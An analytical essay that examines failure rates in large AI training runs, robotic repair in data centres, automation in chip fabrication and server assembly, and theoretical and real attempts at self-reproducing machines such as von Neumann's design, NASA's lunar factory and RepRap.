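*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) is the best-known record of a much larger run, Meta's training of Llama 3 405B on 16,384 GPUs. It covers 54 days, in which the job stopped 466 times. Of these stops, 47 were planned and 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours. Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected stops to confirmed or suspected hardware faults, and GPU problems alone made up 58.7%. The run still spent more than 90% of its time on useful training. If the stops caused all the lost time, they averaged less than 17 minutes each.

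Engineers had to intervene significantly only three times, which is less than 1% of the interruptions. This is strong evidence that software can keep a training run going, but it is little evidence about repair. The figure almost certainly excludes the technicians who replaced failed parts, and Meta does not define "significant". The technicians' work matters over a long run. The run used 2,048 servers, each with eight GPUs, and hardware caused about 327 interruptions. If each of those had permanently disabled a different server, the run would have lost 16% of its servers in 54 days. The real loss would have been smaller, since many faults go away after a restart, but any practical number of spares would eventually run out without repairs.

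A more recent run on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers, according to *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026). Assuming eight GPUs per server again, that is one interruption every 2.6 hours. The rate per server is about 40% lower than in the Llama 3 run, although the two reports may count interruptions slightly differently. Hardware again caused 78% of the interruptions, but faults in high-bandwidth memory had become the most common problem. At the same rate per server, a run on 100,000 GPUs would stop about every 50 minutes.

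Failure rates can differ greatly between systems. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a Meta figure of 7.9 hours between failures for a job on 1,024 GPUs. At that rate per GPU, the Llama 3 run would have stopped about every half hour.

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has published records for all the language-model training on its platform over three months. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) separates explicit failures, which produce an error message, from implicit ones, in which a job hangs or slows down, or the model starts to learn badly. Software typically detects an explicit failure in about a minute and finds the faulty machine in 2 to 15 minutes. Implicit failures can take much longer, and engineers spent more than an hour and a half diagnosing one by hand. Another 9,582 interruptions were deliberate, mostly so engineers could change the code or test new settings.

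*The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) gives ByteDance's totals as 38,236 explicit and 5,948 implicit failures, but attributes them to a system of 9,600 GPUs that did useful work 97% of the time. This cannot be right if the GPUs were running one job, because it would have failed every three minutes, and finding the faulty machine often takes longer than that. The totals make sense for all of ByteDance's jobs together. They suggest that about one failure in seven is implicit, the kind automation handles worst.

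### Faults that give no warning

The hardest faults to find are silent data corruptions, in which a chip gives a wrong answer and nothing reports an error. In 2021, engineers at Google and Meta separately described processor cores in their data centres that did this. Google found a few such cores per several thousand machines. One core encrypted files incorrectly but reversed its own error when decrypting them, so the files came back intact on that core but as gibberish on any other machine.

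At Meta, a program that unpacked compressed files was losing some of them. Engineers traced the problem to a single core that calculated the whole-number part of 1.1^53 as 0 instead of 156. The program used this kind of calculation to work out a file's size, so it treated some files as empty. The same core correctly gave 142 for 1.1^52, so a test using that number would have missed the fault. Error-correcting codes in memory do not help with such faults, because the answer is already wrong when it is stored.

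The same problem now affects GPUs, and ByteDance's engineers call it a critical challenge for training. A wrong number can spread from one GPU to the rest of the model without stopping the job. In the 32,000-GPU run, engineers discovered some corruption only when they evaluated the model, and often had to trace the cause by hand. They responded by running a training calculation on one server at a time, under conditions where a healthy server always gives exactly the same result, so any server that gives a different result is suspect.

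ByteDance's software watches for fivefold jumps in the model's error or in the size of its training updates. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* points out that such a jump appears only after the fault has affected the training. Smaller errors may never trigger the alarm. Running every calculation on two machines would catch most of them, but at about twice the cost. Like Delta's error logs, the published interruption counts leave out faults that nobody noticed.

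### Microsoft's repair robots

Physical repair in most data centres is still manual and usually takes days, or hours in urgent cases, according to Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Self-maintaining [networked] systems*. Their group at Microsoft Research started with network links because these fail often and spare links are expensive. Many links use optical transceivers, small plug-in modules that convert electrical signals to light and back.

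When a link fails, a technician normally starts by reseating the transceiver, which means pulling it out, waiting a few seconds and pushing it back in. This restarts the transceiver and can improve a corroded electrical contact. If the link fails again, the technician cleans the transceiver and the end of the optical fibre, since a speck of dirt can block the light. If the fault persists, the technician replaces the transceiver, then the cable, and finally the network card or switch. Moving a cable can disturb the links beside it, so a careless repair may cause new faults.

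Microsoft built one robot to reseat transceivers and another to clean them. The cleaning robot separates the fibre from the transceiver, photographs both, cleans them if necessary and reconnects them. It inspects a cable with eight fibres in under 30 seconds, faster than a well-trained person, and the whole job takes a few minutes. If it cannot confirm that the parts are clean, it requests human help. Hong and colleagues do not report how often this happens.

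They grade data-centre automation from Level 0, where technicians do everything, to Level 4, where robots carry out every repair without supervision. They place their own work between Level 2, where supervised robots do specialised tasks, and Level 3, where robots complete whole tasks with little supervision. They expect a fully self-maintaining data centre to be many years away.

*Robust Optical Transceiver Manipulation in Cluttered Cable Environments*, by Sarantopoulos, Liu and colleagues, gives a success rate for the reseating robot. The robot's two cameras photograph the switch from several positions, and software builds a three-dimensional model of the cables and the tabs used to pull out the transceivers. A search program then finds a short path for the gripper. The gripper may push cables aside but not upwards, because a cable above it could end up in its grasp. The robot then pulls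 the transceiver partly out and pushes it back in.

The robot succeeded in 25 of 30 trials, or 83.3%. With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be from about 66% to 93%. Most failures occurred at the edges of the switch, where the cables were bundled more tightly. The tests used a single row of cables, whereas some real racks have several rows that overlap. In 1,000 simulated scenes the success rate was 92.6%, but the simulation gave the planner the exact position of every cable and checked only that the gripper reached the right place. The real trials also tested the cameras, the grip and the reseating.

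Hong and colleagues suggest that once several links on a switch have needed reseating, robots could reseat all its transceivers as a precaution. At the measured rate, a robot would fail on about six of the transceivers in a 36-port switch. Even if the failed attempts did no damage, a technician would have to finish the job, which would reduce the benefit.

Microsoft's *CRAFT*, a web page about the company's robotics team, describes work on harder tasks. One robot removes and replaces all the connectors on a switch for Nvidia's GB200 system, locating each port by measuring the force on the connector. In another set-up, one arm parts the cables with a chopstick-like tool while a second inserts a transceiver. Microsoft claims a "high success rate" for inserting connectors but gives no number.

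### Trials at other companies

Analog Devices, a chip maker, has tested a robot arm on a model of a data-centre switch with 3D-printed panels. The arm pulls out a fibre connector, wipes it on a cleaning pad and plugs it back in. *Industrial Dexterity Benchmark* (He, Laufer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the robot was trained on about 100 human demonstrations of each phase. The best version, which had one camera on the wrist and another viewing the scene, succeeded at grasping and inserting the connector 76% of the time. A version with only the wrist camera succeeded 36% of the time. Each version had 48 trials.

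The 76% success rate does not include the cleaning. Every other port on the board was empty because the two-fingered gripper could not work among tightly packed cables, and in that respect the test was easier than Microsoft's. But the robot had to remove the connector completely and then line it up with its port again, whereas Microsoft's robot never took the transceiver all the way out. Both success rates are far too low for a robot to work alone on live equipment, since about one attempt in every four or six fails and a failure could leave a link disconnected.

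Meta is testing robots in working data centres. WIRED revealed the trials in August 2026, drawing on interviews with anonymous current and former employees. *Meta prova i robot nei data center* (Bai, 2026) summarises the report. Meta is testing an arm from the robot maker Kinova that can turn servers off and on, and another robot that swaps network cables. It already uses a much simpler device, a mechanical finger that presses the power button of a Mac Mini or similar machine at a remote operator's command. According to TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), the trials also include robots from Watney Robotics and ABB, and one task is reseating hardware.

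People still supervise the robots, and Techstrong IT lists speed, battery life and complicated surroundings among their limitations. An older wheeled robot that tracks inventory is also being tested for inspecting failures, but its camera cannot distinguish red indicator lights from green ones, according to tbreak. Meta has not commented on the trials or published a success rate, so outsiders cannot tell how often technicians have to take over or whether the robots have damaged anything.

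The most widely repeated number from the trials, 80%, is weak evidence because it is one technician's estimate of the effect on some people's work if the trials succeed. The headline of TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* suggests more broadly that the robots could replace up to 80% of the human workload.

Google said in 2024 that it was testing robots in its data centres. RoboticsTomorrow's *Data Centers Are Expanding* (2026) describes a video of tall mobile machines moving materials and handling media, but this doesn't show that they could replace a failed part. Amazon has discussed using robots to recycle components. Fortune (2026) reports that AI companies also use four-legged robots to patrol their sites and watch over the equipment, but not to repair it.

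### Equipment designed for robots

Most of these robots have to work with equipment that engineers designed for human hands.

| Robot | Parts handled | Success rate | Human help | Changes to the equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, reseating | Optical transceivers | 83.3% of 30 trials | Not stated | Position markers on the switch |
| Microsoft, cleaning | Transceivers and fibre ends | Not published | A person takes over if inspection fails | None reported |
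| Microsoft, connectors | All connectors on a GB200 switch | "High", no figure | Not stated | None reported |
| Analog Devices | One fibre connector | 76%, excluding cleaning | About 100 demonstrations per phase | Model board, other ports empty |
| Meta's trials | Network cables, power controls, seated parts | Not published | Supervision | None reported |

A large cloud company may use dozens of transceiver designs. The end that plugs into the switch is standardised, but the end that people hold varies in shape, colour, material and stiffness. Hong and colleagues therefore recommend redesigning the hardware so that robots can grip it more easily. They also reject humanoid robots for most repairs, because technicians' fingers often do not fit between the cables. However, Paul Golding of Analog Devices told WIRED that more and more customers hope to run data centres with humanoids, partly because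 the buildings could then be kept hotter and unlit.

Robots already do well in storage systems built around them. Machines have loaded and unloaded backup tapes for many years, as Information Age's *Meta's robots threaten data centre jobs* notes. The tapes come in identical cartridges, with no loose cables in the way. For Project Silica, which stores data in glass, Microsoft designed the library and its robots together. The robots carry the glass between the shelves and the machines that read and write it. Fetching a working cartridge is much simpler than diagnosing a faulty server, but designing servers and robots together could make replacing a part almost as easy as fetching a cartridge.

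*Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) applies this idea to data centres in space, where no technician could step in. The proposal puts processors, storage and transceivers in cartridges. A dedicated machine would remove a faulty cartridge, set it aside, insert a replacement, test its electrical, optical and cooling connections, and return the bay to service. Robot arms would exchange larger parts such as power supplies and batteries. Either two arms could reach each critical part or one arm could reposition the other, so a broken arm would not stop all repairs. This is only a design, and it covers only exchanging parts, so the replacement cartridges would still have to come from a factory.

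## Observations of chip factories and computer assembly

Factories that make computer parts differ greatly in how much of their work is automated. In a modern chip factory, a wafer can go through most of its processing without anyone touching it. When AI servers are assembled, people still plug in many of the internal cables by hand.

### What runs without hands in a chip factory

Wafers travel in sealed pods of up to 25. In a large factory, vehicles on ceiling rails lower each pod onto a machine and collect it when the machine has finished. Factories keep people away from the wafers partly because people shed particles, and a single particle can ruin a chip. If defects land at random with a density of D per square centimetre, the share of chips of area A that have no defects is e^(−A × D). For a chip of 1 cm², cutting the density from 1 to 0.1 raises that share from 37% to 90%.

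Scheduling software chooses where each pod of wafers goes next. This is harder than on a car assembly line, because a wafer returns to the same types of machine dozens of times as its layers build up, so new wafers and nearly finished ones often need the same machines. Some steps also have time limits. For example, a freshly cleaned surface starts to oxidise in air, so the software should not send a wafer for cleaning until the next machine is about to become free.

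Inspection machines photograph the wafer and compare each chip with its neighbours. The chips should be identical, so any difference may be a defect. An electron microscope images the possible defects in more detail, and software sorts them into types such as scratches and particles. Comparing chips cannot reveal a mask flaw that repeats on every chip, so other machines check the masks against the design file.

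Computers also work out the pattern on each mask, which differs from the pattern in the layout. Factories print many layers using light with a wavelength of 193 nm, in lines as narrow as about 40 nm. At that scale the light spreads, which rounds corners and shortens lines. In optical proximity correction, a program simulates the printed result, compares it with the intended shape, moves the edges of the mask pattern slightly, and repeats until the difference is small enough. A chip has billions of shapes, too many to correct by hand, but engineers still calibrate the simulation's optical model with measurements from test wafers.

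### One control loop, step by step

The output of chipmaking machines drifts as they run. For example, residue builds up in a deposition chamber, so a recipe that produced a 100 nm film last week may produce a 104 nm film today. Run-to-run control corrects for this by adjusting the recipe between wafers or batches.

Suppose that the target is 100 nm and that experiments have shown the film to grow by 2 nm per second. The controller's model is:

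thickness = 2 × time + offset

The offset starts at zero, so the first wafer gets 50 seconds. The loop then runs as follows.

1. A gauge shines light on the finished wafer and calculates the film's thickness from the reflection. It reads 104 nm.
2. The controller subtracts the 100 nm that 50 seconds of growth should have given. This wafer therefore suggests an offset of 4 nm.
3. Part of the difference may be measurement error, so the controller takes a weighted average of the new value and the old one: 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 0 = 1.2 nm.
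4. It solves the model for the time that would give 100 nm: (100 − 1.2) / 2 = 49.4 seconds.
5. The factory's software loads 49.4 seconds into the recipe for the next wafer.

If the chamber really is depositing 4 nm too much, the next film will be 102.8 nm thick. Each correction leaves 70% of the error, so after six corrections the film is within half a nanometre of the target. If the reading was a fluke, the next film is only 1.2 nm too thin, whereas a controller that used the whole error would have made it 4 nm too thin. A larger weight corrects real changes faster but reacts more to noise. The controller lags behind a steady drift. If the offset grew by 0.3 nm per wafer, the error would settle at the drift divided by the weight, which is 0.3 / 0.3, or 1 nm.

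The loop can correct for an inaccurate model but not for an inaccurate gauge. If the film actually grew by 3 nm per second, the first wafer would be badly wrong, but the errors would still shrink with every wafer. If the gauge reads 4 nm too high, the controller shortens the recipe until every film is 4 nm too thin, while its records show every wafer on target.

### What people still do

Tracing that kind of fault usually takes an engineer. The first sign might be a poor electrical test result weeks later, after the wafer has passed through hundreds of other steps. Monitoring software can recognise a pattern of pressure or temperature and link it to a known cause. If the fault is unfamiliar, someone has to guess the cause and devise a test, such as running similar wafers through two chambers and measuring both with a different gauge.

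People also develop the process that the controllers keep steady. In the example, engineers chose the target of 100 nm and ran the experiments to measure the growth rate. A new manufacturing process has hundreds of such steps, and changing one can disrupt another much later in the sequence.

The machines need people to install them. ASML's newest type of lithography machine arrives in about 250 crates, and about 250 engineers reportedly need six months to assemble it. Other companies supply the blank wafers, gases, chemicals and spare parts, and a factory that ran out of any of them would soon stop.

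Staffing plans indicate how much human work remains. TSMC said in 2024 that three planned factories in Arizona, costing about $65 billion, would employ about 6,000 people. That is roughly $11 million of investment per job, so the factories would have few workers relative to equipment, but they would be far from fully automated. Some manufacturers cannot find enough skilled people to fill open technician positions, which Plant Services' *Maintenance Mindset* gives as a reason to use maintenance robots.

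### A robot that maintains chip-making machines

The best-known of these robots is Dextro, which the equipment maker Lam Research introduced in December 2024. It helps maintain etching machines, which remove material from the wafer and gradually wear out some of their own parts. According to Lam's announcement in Semiconductor Digest, a typical factory has hundreds of machines that need regular, complex maintenance. Even a robot that does only a few routine jobs could therefore save a lot of time.

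Lam Research's maintenance robot, Dextro, is an arm on a mobile base with interchangeable tools for three tasks, including cleaning the etching chamber and replacing worn parts. Tom's Hardware's *Lam Research unveils Dextro, a maintenance robot for fabs* reports Lam's claim that the robot installs replacement parts more than twice as accurately as people do. A badly seated part can affect every wafer that the machine processes afterwards. Lam also says that several advanced factories use the robot, and a Samsung executive praises its "error-free maintenance" in Cleanroom Technology's *Lam Research unveils fab maintenance robot for semiconductor production* (2025).

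Dextro still needs a human operator to control it, according to *Lam Research Introduces Dextro* (Price, 2024), although it saves a team of technicians from reaching into the machine. Accuracy is also only one part of maintenance. A better measure of Dextro's value would be technician hours per machine before and after a factory started using it.

### Packaging and circuit boards

Packaging and circuit-board assembly are also highly automated. In packaging, machines pick chips from the sawn wafer, place them on a base and make the electrical connections. In board assembly, a printer pushes solder paste through a stencil, placement machines set components on the paste, an oven melts the paste, and cameras check the joints.

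Placement machines are fast partly because component makers supply the parts on reels of tape, with every part in the same position and facing the same way. The machine doesn't have to search for each part or work out how to grasp it. Someone still has to load the right reels, and large or oddly shaped parts may need a separate machine or have to be placed by hand.

Manufacturers have recently begun using AI to help manage these factories. EconoTimes' *Foxconn Reports 2.48x Faster Training on DGX SuperPOD With DGX GB200 Systems* (2026) reports that Foxconn, the world's largest contract electronics maker, claims AI cut the labour needed for production scheduling by 25%. Foxconn also claims a "correction rate" above 90% on one board line, which is hard to judge without knowing how serious the errors were. NVIDIA has published a reference design for a "factory manager" agent that monitors live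 data and directs other agents and machines when something goes wrong.

### Why servers are harder to assemble

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says in the company's *Built in Fort Worth* that a GB300 system, a rack of AI servers, has about 1.5 million parts and weighs two tons. Machines put most of those parts on circuit boards before final assembly. Final assembly then consists of fitting large, heavy or flexible pieces together in tight spaces.

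NVIDIA's *How Dell Technologies Is Building the Engines of AI Factories* describes employees sliding trays into racks of the earlier GB200 model. Dell can build, test, ship and hand over a rack in 24 hours. Instrumental, which sells software that inspects servers during assembly, lists common defects such as half-closed latches, bent pins and misrouted cables.

Some factories therefore use AI to check human work. Foxconn uses software to analyze video of assembly and check that it follows the standard procedure. NVIDIA credits this with a 3% rise in first-pass yield, the share of units that pass their tests without rework. People do the physical work and a computer does part of the checking, the reverse of the arrangement with Dextro.

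### The humanoid robots in Houston

In June 2025, BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia, Foxconn in talks to deploy humanoid robots* (2025) reported that the two companies hoped to use humanoid robots at a new Foxconn factory in Houston. Foxconn confirmed the plan in October. The target had been the first quarter of 2026, according to Reuters' *Foxconn to deploy humanoid robots at Houston AI server plant* (2025).

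Foxconn started later and with few robots. *Foxconn’s Humanoid Push Will Start Small in Houston, Engineer Says* (Tuddenham and Sahota, 2026) quotes a Foxconn engineer who expected "fewer than 10" robots on a GB300 server line in mid-April. At the end of October, an executive said the company had deployed more than 10 at its Texas sites "for internal use" (Reuters, *Foxconn working on new tie-up with OpenAI, says no AI bubble*, 2026). Foxconn has six factory buildings in Houston, so a dozen or so robots can account for only a tiny part of the work.

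Foxconn's humanoid robots have wheels instead of legs. At a trade show, the company demonstrated them moving parts and fastening screws, which are among the easier jobs in server assembly. "Internal use" could mean regular production or extended trials. The deployment shows that Foxconn is willing to try humanoids, but the company does not appear to have released an output or error rate for them, so it is unclear how well they do the job.

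### Robots that fit busbars and cables

ServerNews' *Машины, которые делают машины* reports numbers that Nvidia and Foxconn released for a different project, in which robots do two of the harder steps in building GB300 test trays. Nvidia uses these trays to test its computers before delivery, so the robots were making test equipment in fairly small quantities rather than the servers that customers buy.

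The first step is fitting a busbar, a metal bar that carries power across the tray. The robot must pick it up, place it and fasten it with screws at 16 points. It succeeded more than 95% of the time, against a target of 99.5%, and took 160 seconds, against a target of 124. The second step is plugging in two large and two small connectors with cables attached. The robots succeeded 90–95% of the time and took an average of 40 seconds per cable, or 160 seconds for all four, against a target of 72.

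If the connector rate applies to each cable separately, the robots would fit all four at the first attempt only 66–81% of the time. According to ServerNews, Nvidia considers the technology unready for mass use, partly because of problems in coordinating the robots. Focus Taiwan's *Nvidia, Hon Hai use robots to improve GB300 assembly success rates* (2026) reports the companies' claim of an improvement, presumably over earlier attempts at automation, since a factory would not keep a worker who failed to fit one cable in ten.

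Much of the engineering dealt with reflective surfaces and parts that move. 世界新聞網's *Nvidia攜鴻海攻AI 機器人幫大忙 伺服器產線自動化首曝光*, a Chinese-language report, describes 3D-printed fingers that adapt to the part, force sensors, and a model trained to locate small connectors among reflections. It also says that a "100% automated" line built racks of Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next system. That is hard to reconcile with the connector results unless "100% automated" covers only some stages of production.

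Outsiders would find it hard to repeat this kind of test. For example, *PAKT* (2026) trained robots on a busbar task from a real electronics factory, but it omits the full geometry of the parts for confidentiality reasons.

### Measured output and error rates

The most complete factory record from 2026 covers electric motor assembly, which is similar to computer assembly. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026), a robot inserted and soldered three cables on each motor. It made 108 motors in about 5 hours 10 minutes, and the finished motors went through the factory's normal electrical and pull tests.

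Three other studies measured inserting cables or connectors in experiments. *MCFR* (2026) used camera images to estimate how far out of line the two halves of a small board connector were, first roughly and then precisely. It made 50 attempts with each of eight connector types. *Behavioral Cloning for Robotic Connector Assembly* (2026) trained a robot on human demonstrations with five connector types. *Automated Terminal-to-Housing Assembly System for Flat Ribbon Cable Harness* (2026) covered the whole job of lining up a flat cable and pushing it into its plastic housing.

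| Task | Setting | Success rate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting and soldering motor cables | Factory run | 99.4% of 324 operations | 159 s per motor, people 141 s |
| GB300 busbar | Test-tray project | Over 95% | 160 s, target 124 s |
| GB300 cable connectors | Test-tray project | 90–95% | 40 s each, target 72 s for four |
| Small board connectors, eight types | Testbed | 99.25% of 400 attempts | Not compared |
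| Connectors learned from demonstrations, five types | Experiment | 92.8% | Not compared |
| Ribbon cable into housing | Experiment | 83.75% of 80 attempts | About 15 s at full speed |

The motor robot was about 13% slower than experienced workers by its nominal cycle time, which excludes safety pauses and slowdowns. Over the whole run of 108 motors, it averaged 172 seconds per motor, which was 22% slower than the workers. Its pace was steadier, though, because people occasionally took more than three minutes when they had to correct a mistake.

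A 99.4% success rate is low for a product with many connections. At that rate, a rack with 200 connectors would have an average of 1.2 bad connections. A robot can often try again, and if retries were as likely to succeed as first attempts, one retry would raise a 95% success rate to 99.75%. But the robot has to detect the failure first. Both failures in the motor run happened because the software registered a successful insertion too early, so the robot moved on with a loose cable.

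### Prepared and unprepared settings

When the ribbon-cable experiment tested the two phases separately, the robot aligned the loose cable 86% of the time and inserted an already aligned cable 98% of the time. The robot does better when people or earlier machines have fixed more of the scene in advance. Wafer pods and component reels fix nearly everything, which is why robots have handled them reliably for decades. Less is fixed when a cable hangs in front of a socket, and less still in a damaged server where a technician has routed the cables differently.

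Researchers are reducing the preparation that robots need for each new task. According to The Indian Express' *Skild AI, Nvidia deploy robot brain on Blackwell assembly lines*, robots usually need extensive engineering when a process changes, so the robotics company Skild AI is supplying a general-purpose model for Foxconn's Houston lines. The robot in *Behavioral Cloning for Robotic Connector Assembly* needed about an hour of demonstrations, and new ones for each connector. Docca (2026) reports in *Practice Makes Precise* that GR00T 2, an Nvidia robot model that Foxconn is applying to server manufacturing, averaged 71% success on 50 tasks after one demonstration of each and 95% after five.

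GR00T 2 completed 40 of the 50 tasks "at least once" without any demonstrations. A robot that failed 19 times and then succeeded would meet that standard, so the result is evidence of some ability to start on an unfamiliar task but very little evidence of reliability.

AI agents can also do some of the engineers' work. In Nvidia's ENPIRE project, coding agents wrote control programs for robot arms and improved them by testing them on real equipment. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reveals AI robots that taught themselves to install GPUs into motherboards* describes one arm passing a graphics card to another, which lined it up with the slot and pushed it in. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's AI agents taught robots to install GPUs into motherboards* reports a 99% success rate on tasks including this one. This laboratory work is a clear case of computers learning to assemble a computer. The headline's "without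 any human help" applies only to the training, because researchers picked the tasks and provided the arms, the card and the motherboard.

### Running a line and choosing a product

A chip factory can make many products on the same machines, and software can switch between them by loading masks and recipes that people have already prepared. For a new chip, somebody must supply a layout and masks, and perhaps test new recipes and find a supplier for a new material. A new circuit board needs its own stencil, reels and placement program.

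The control software cannot make that choice. The film controller described above can vary the deposition time to reach 100 nm, but its model provides no way to change the target to 80 nm or assess whether a chip with thinner films would be useful. Years of running without a fault would not change this. A language model could propose a new product by writing a specification and the code for a circuit, and a factory manager agent could pass on the order. People would then have to make the preparations before the order could go ahead.

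## Theoretical models of machines that make machines

A chip factory depends on other companies for its machines, masks and chemicals. Since the 1940s, mathematicians and engineers have studied whether a machine could build a complete copy of itself without suppliers. In theory it can if the right parts are available, but obtaining those parts is a much harder problem.

### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

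Two old arguments seemed to rule out a machine that copies itself. One was that machines can make only things simpler than themselves, as a car factory is more complex than the cars it makes. The other was that the machine would need a description of itself, which would have to include a description of the description, and so on forever.

In the late 1940s, John von Neumann, a Hungarian-American mathematician who worked on some of the first electronic computers, described a machine that reproduces itself in three steps. *From Idea to Reality* explains that the machine has a building unit, a copying unit, a control unit, and a tape that holds a coded description of all three.

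1. The building unit follows the tape as instructions and makes a new set of units.
2. The copying unit duplicates the tape symbol by symbol, without interpreting it.
3. The control unit gives the second tape to the new machine and starts it.

The tape does not have to describe itself, because the copying unit can duplicate it without interpreting it. This avoids an endless series of descriptions.

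A short computer program can use the same method. This one, in Python, prints exactly its own text:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The text stored in `s` corresponds to the tape. The second line uses this text twice, as a template for the whole program and as the data that fills the gap in the template.

The design also allows a machine to have offspring more complex than itself. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* writes the description of a machine X as Φ(X). If A, B and C are the three units and D is another machine, such as a calculator, then a tape holding Φ(A + B + C + D) gives each copy its own calculator. A change to the part of the tape that describes D produces a different calculator, and later generations inherit the change. Von Neumann wanted machines that could evolve in this way, and copying alone did not interest him much because even a crystal can do it.

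Von Neumann first imagined the machine surrounded by spare parts, picking them up one at a time and throwing back any not listed on its tape. To allow a rigorous proof, he moved the problem to a grid of squares. Each square is in one of 29 states, and its next state depends on its present state and those of its four neighbours. The building unit extends an arm of active squares into a blank region and sets the squares there to the states listed on the tape.

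Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine and its tape take up about 200,000 squares, far too many for the computers of the time. He died in 1957 with the manuscript unfinished, and other researchers filled in the missing parts. In *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*, Pesavento (1995) presented the first version to run on a computer, with some simplifications.

### What the proof assumes

The proof shows that self-reproduction involves no logical contradiction. However, it applies to a world where any blank square can become any component once it receives the right signals. The machine needs no fuel, and nothing in it wears out.

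How hard it is for a machine to copy itself depends heavily on what counts as a part. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) gives the example of a robot that "reproduces" by putting a fuse into another robot that is complete except for the fuse. Some real machines are close to this. *RepRap* (Jones, Haufe and colleagues, 2011) describes a robot from 2003 that assembled a copy of itself in 135 seconds from a few ready-made sections. Von Neumann advised choosing parts that were neither so large that the problem disappeared nor so small that it became unmanageable.

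The grid machine would also be bad at repair. It cannot read the states of an unfamiliar group of squares, so it could not diagnose a damaged machine. A stray active square in the building area could spoil a copy without the building unit detecting it. In the 1970s, Richard Laing worked out designs in which two machines can inspect and rebuild each other. For a chip, though, keeping the layout file would be far easier than examining billions of transistors.

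### Manufacturing closure

To copy itself from raw materials, a machine would need complete manufacturing closure, the ability to supply everything itself. *Are self replicating machines feasible* points out that this includes every tool used to make the parts. Freitas and Gilbreath also require the machine to provide its own energy and control. For each requirement, they ask whether the machine can make every kind of thing it needs, make enough of each, and make them fast enough.

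Filling one gap can open others. If a factory cannot make ball bearings, its designers can add a grinding machine, but the grinding machine may contain parts that the factory cannot make either. Suppose that every new kind of part requires, on average, *x* further kinds. A factory that starts with 1,000 kinds will then need:

1,000 + 1,000*x* + 1,000*x*² + … = 1,000 / (1 − *x*)

That gives 2,000 kinds if *x* is 0.5, 10,000 if *x* is 0.9, and infinitely many if *x* is 1 or more.

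Freitas and Gilbreath repeat an argument that the list must end because the world contains a finite number of kinds of machine, and those machines make one another. This is true, but the list could still be as long as an inventory of all the world's industry. Freitas and Gilbreath acknowledge that nobody knows the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy. The argument also relies on an economy in which people do much of the work.

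### NASA's lunar factory

Freitas and Gilbreath's book came out of a NASA workshop in 1980, where one team designed a factory that would build copies of itself on the Moon. A spacecraft would deliver a "seed" of about 100 tonnes. Five robots would melt the lunar soil into a floor of basalt slabs, others would dig up material, and a canopy of solar cells would provide power. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe the three main production sections, which would extract chemicals, make parts and electronics, and assemble the parts into machines. After a year of setup, the factory would produce 100 tonnes of equipment a year, enough for one copy.

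The team estimated that a full description of the factory, including a map of the site, would take 272 billion bits. This description, which corresponds to von Neumann's tape, comes to 34 gigabytes. That fits on a cheap memory stick today, so storage is no longer a serious obstacle.

The team's most detailed calculation concerned chemical elements. To find how many kilograms of soil the factory must process for each kilogram of machine, it used:

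R = O / (E × I)

O is the element's share of the finished machine, I is its share of the soil, and E is the share of it that the factory extracts, which the team assumed to be 93%. Aluminium makes up 6.8% of the soil, so a machine that was 10% aluminium would need 0.10 / (0.93 × 0.068), or about 1.6 kg of soil per kilogram of machine. Copper makes up only 14.4 parts per million, so a machine that was 1% copper would need about 750 kg.

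The rarest ingredient determines how much soil is needed, so designing machines without it reduces the amount, for instance by using aluminium wire. The team's design used 18 elements and needed 45 kg of soil per kilogram of machine. A factory with the same mixture of 84 elements as American industry would have needed 2,984 kg per kilogram. In both cases, about 14 kg of soil per kilogram was enough to supply more than 90% of the material.

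These figures show only that the Moon has the necessary elements. Silicon is the second most common element in lunar soil, but it would still have to be made into chips.

### The missing 4%

Freitas and Gilbreath cite studies of manufacturing in space that found closure of 90–96% achievable. Those studies covered factories that made other products, so they do not show that the lunar factory could reach the same level. If it did reach 96% by mass, each 100-tonne copy would need 4 tonnes from Earth.

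The mass of imported parts needed each year grows as fast as the number of factories. If that number doubled every working year, as in the team's basic model, there would be 524,288 factories after 20 working years. The half built in the last year would need about a million tonnes of imported parts. If Earth could send only 400 tonnes a year, the Moon could gain at most 100 factories a year, however many it already had, and growth would be linear instead of exponential.

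The growth the team predicts is also slower than it first appears. The book says that output could reach about a million tonnes a year "in just 10 years", but its table shows that these are working years, each equal to two calendar years, presumably because the solar panels would be in darkness half the time. The prediction also assumes that all the factories cooperate perfectly to build each new one. In the basic model, output after ten working years is 51,200 tonnes.

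Mass is a poor measure of dependence. Chips are among the parts that Freitas and Gilbreath suggest sending from Earth, because they are light and hard to make. A few kilograms of chips could control an entire factory, which would then be more than 99.9% self-sufficient by mass but unable to build a working copy without chips from Earth. Making modern chips on the Moon would require far more equipment than the seed contains. ASML's newest lithography machine alone weighs about 150 tonnes, 1.5 times as much as the whole seed. A lunar factory could use older and simpler chips, but making them would still require pure chemicals, masks and a very clean place to work.

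### RepRap

Engineers have measured the closure of a real machine, RepRap, a 3D printer designed at the University of Bath. It builds objects by melting plastic thread and depositing it in thin layers. By May 2008, a RepRap had printed all the plastic parts for a second one, except a belt tensioner that the second printer made for itself. People bought the motors, electronics and steel rods, and assembled the machine by hand.

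Jones and colleagues report that the printer makes 48% of its own parts excluding nuts, bolts and washers, but only 13% including them. A machine with 1,000 parts would therefore have about 730 fasteners, 130 printed parts and 140 other bought parts. They suggest that builders could glue a similar machine together instead of bolting it. This would raise the share of printed parts from 13% to 48% without bringing the printer any closer to making a motor.

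The second model weighs 7 kg and contains about 1.1 litres of printed plastic, which makes up roughly a fifth of its mass. RepRap's website gives a different figure, 70%. According to the site, future versions will print their own circuits but not the chips.

RepRap's designers left assembly to people, who are better at it. They compared the printer and its users to clover and the bees that pollinate it, since people help the printer reproduce and it makes useful things for them. The design makes sense on Earth, where people can help, but RepRap's success is therefore little evidence about machines that must reproduce without them.

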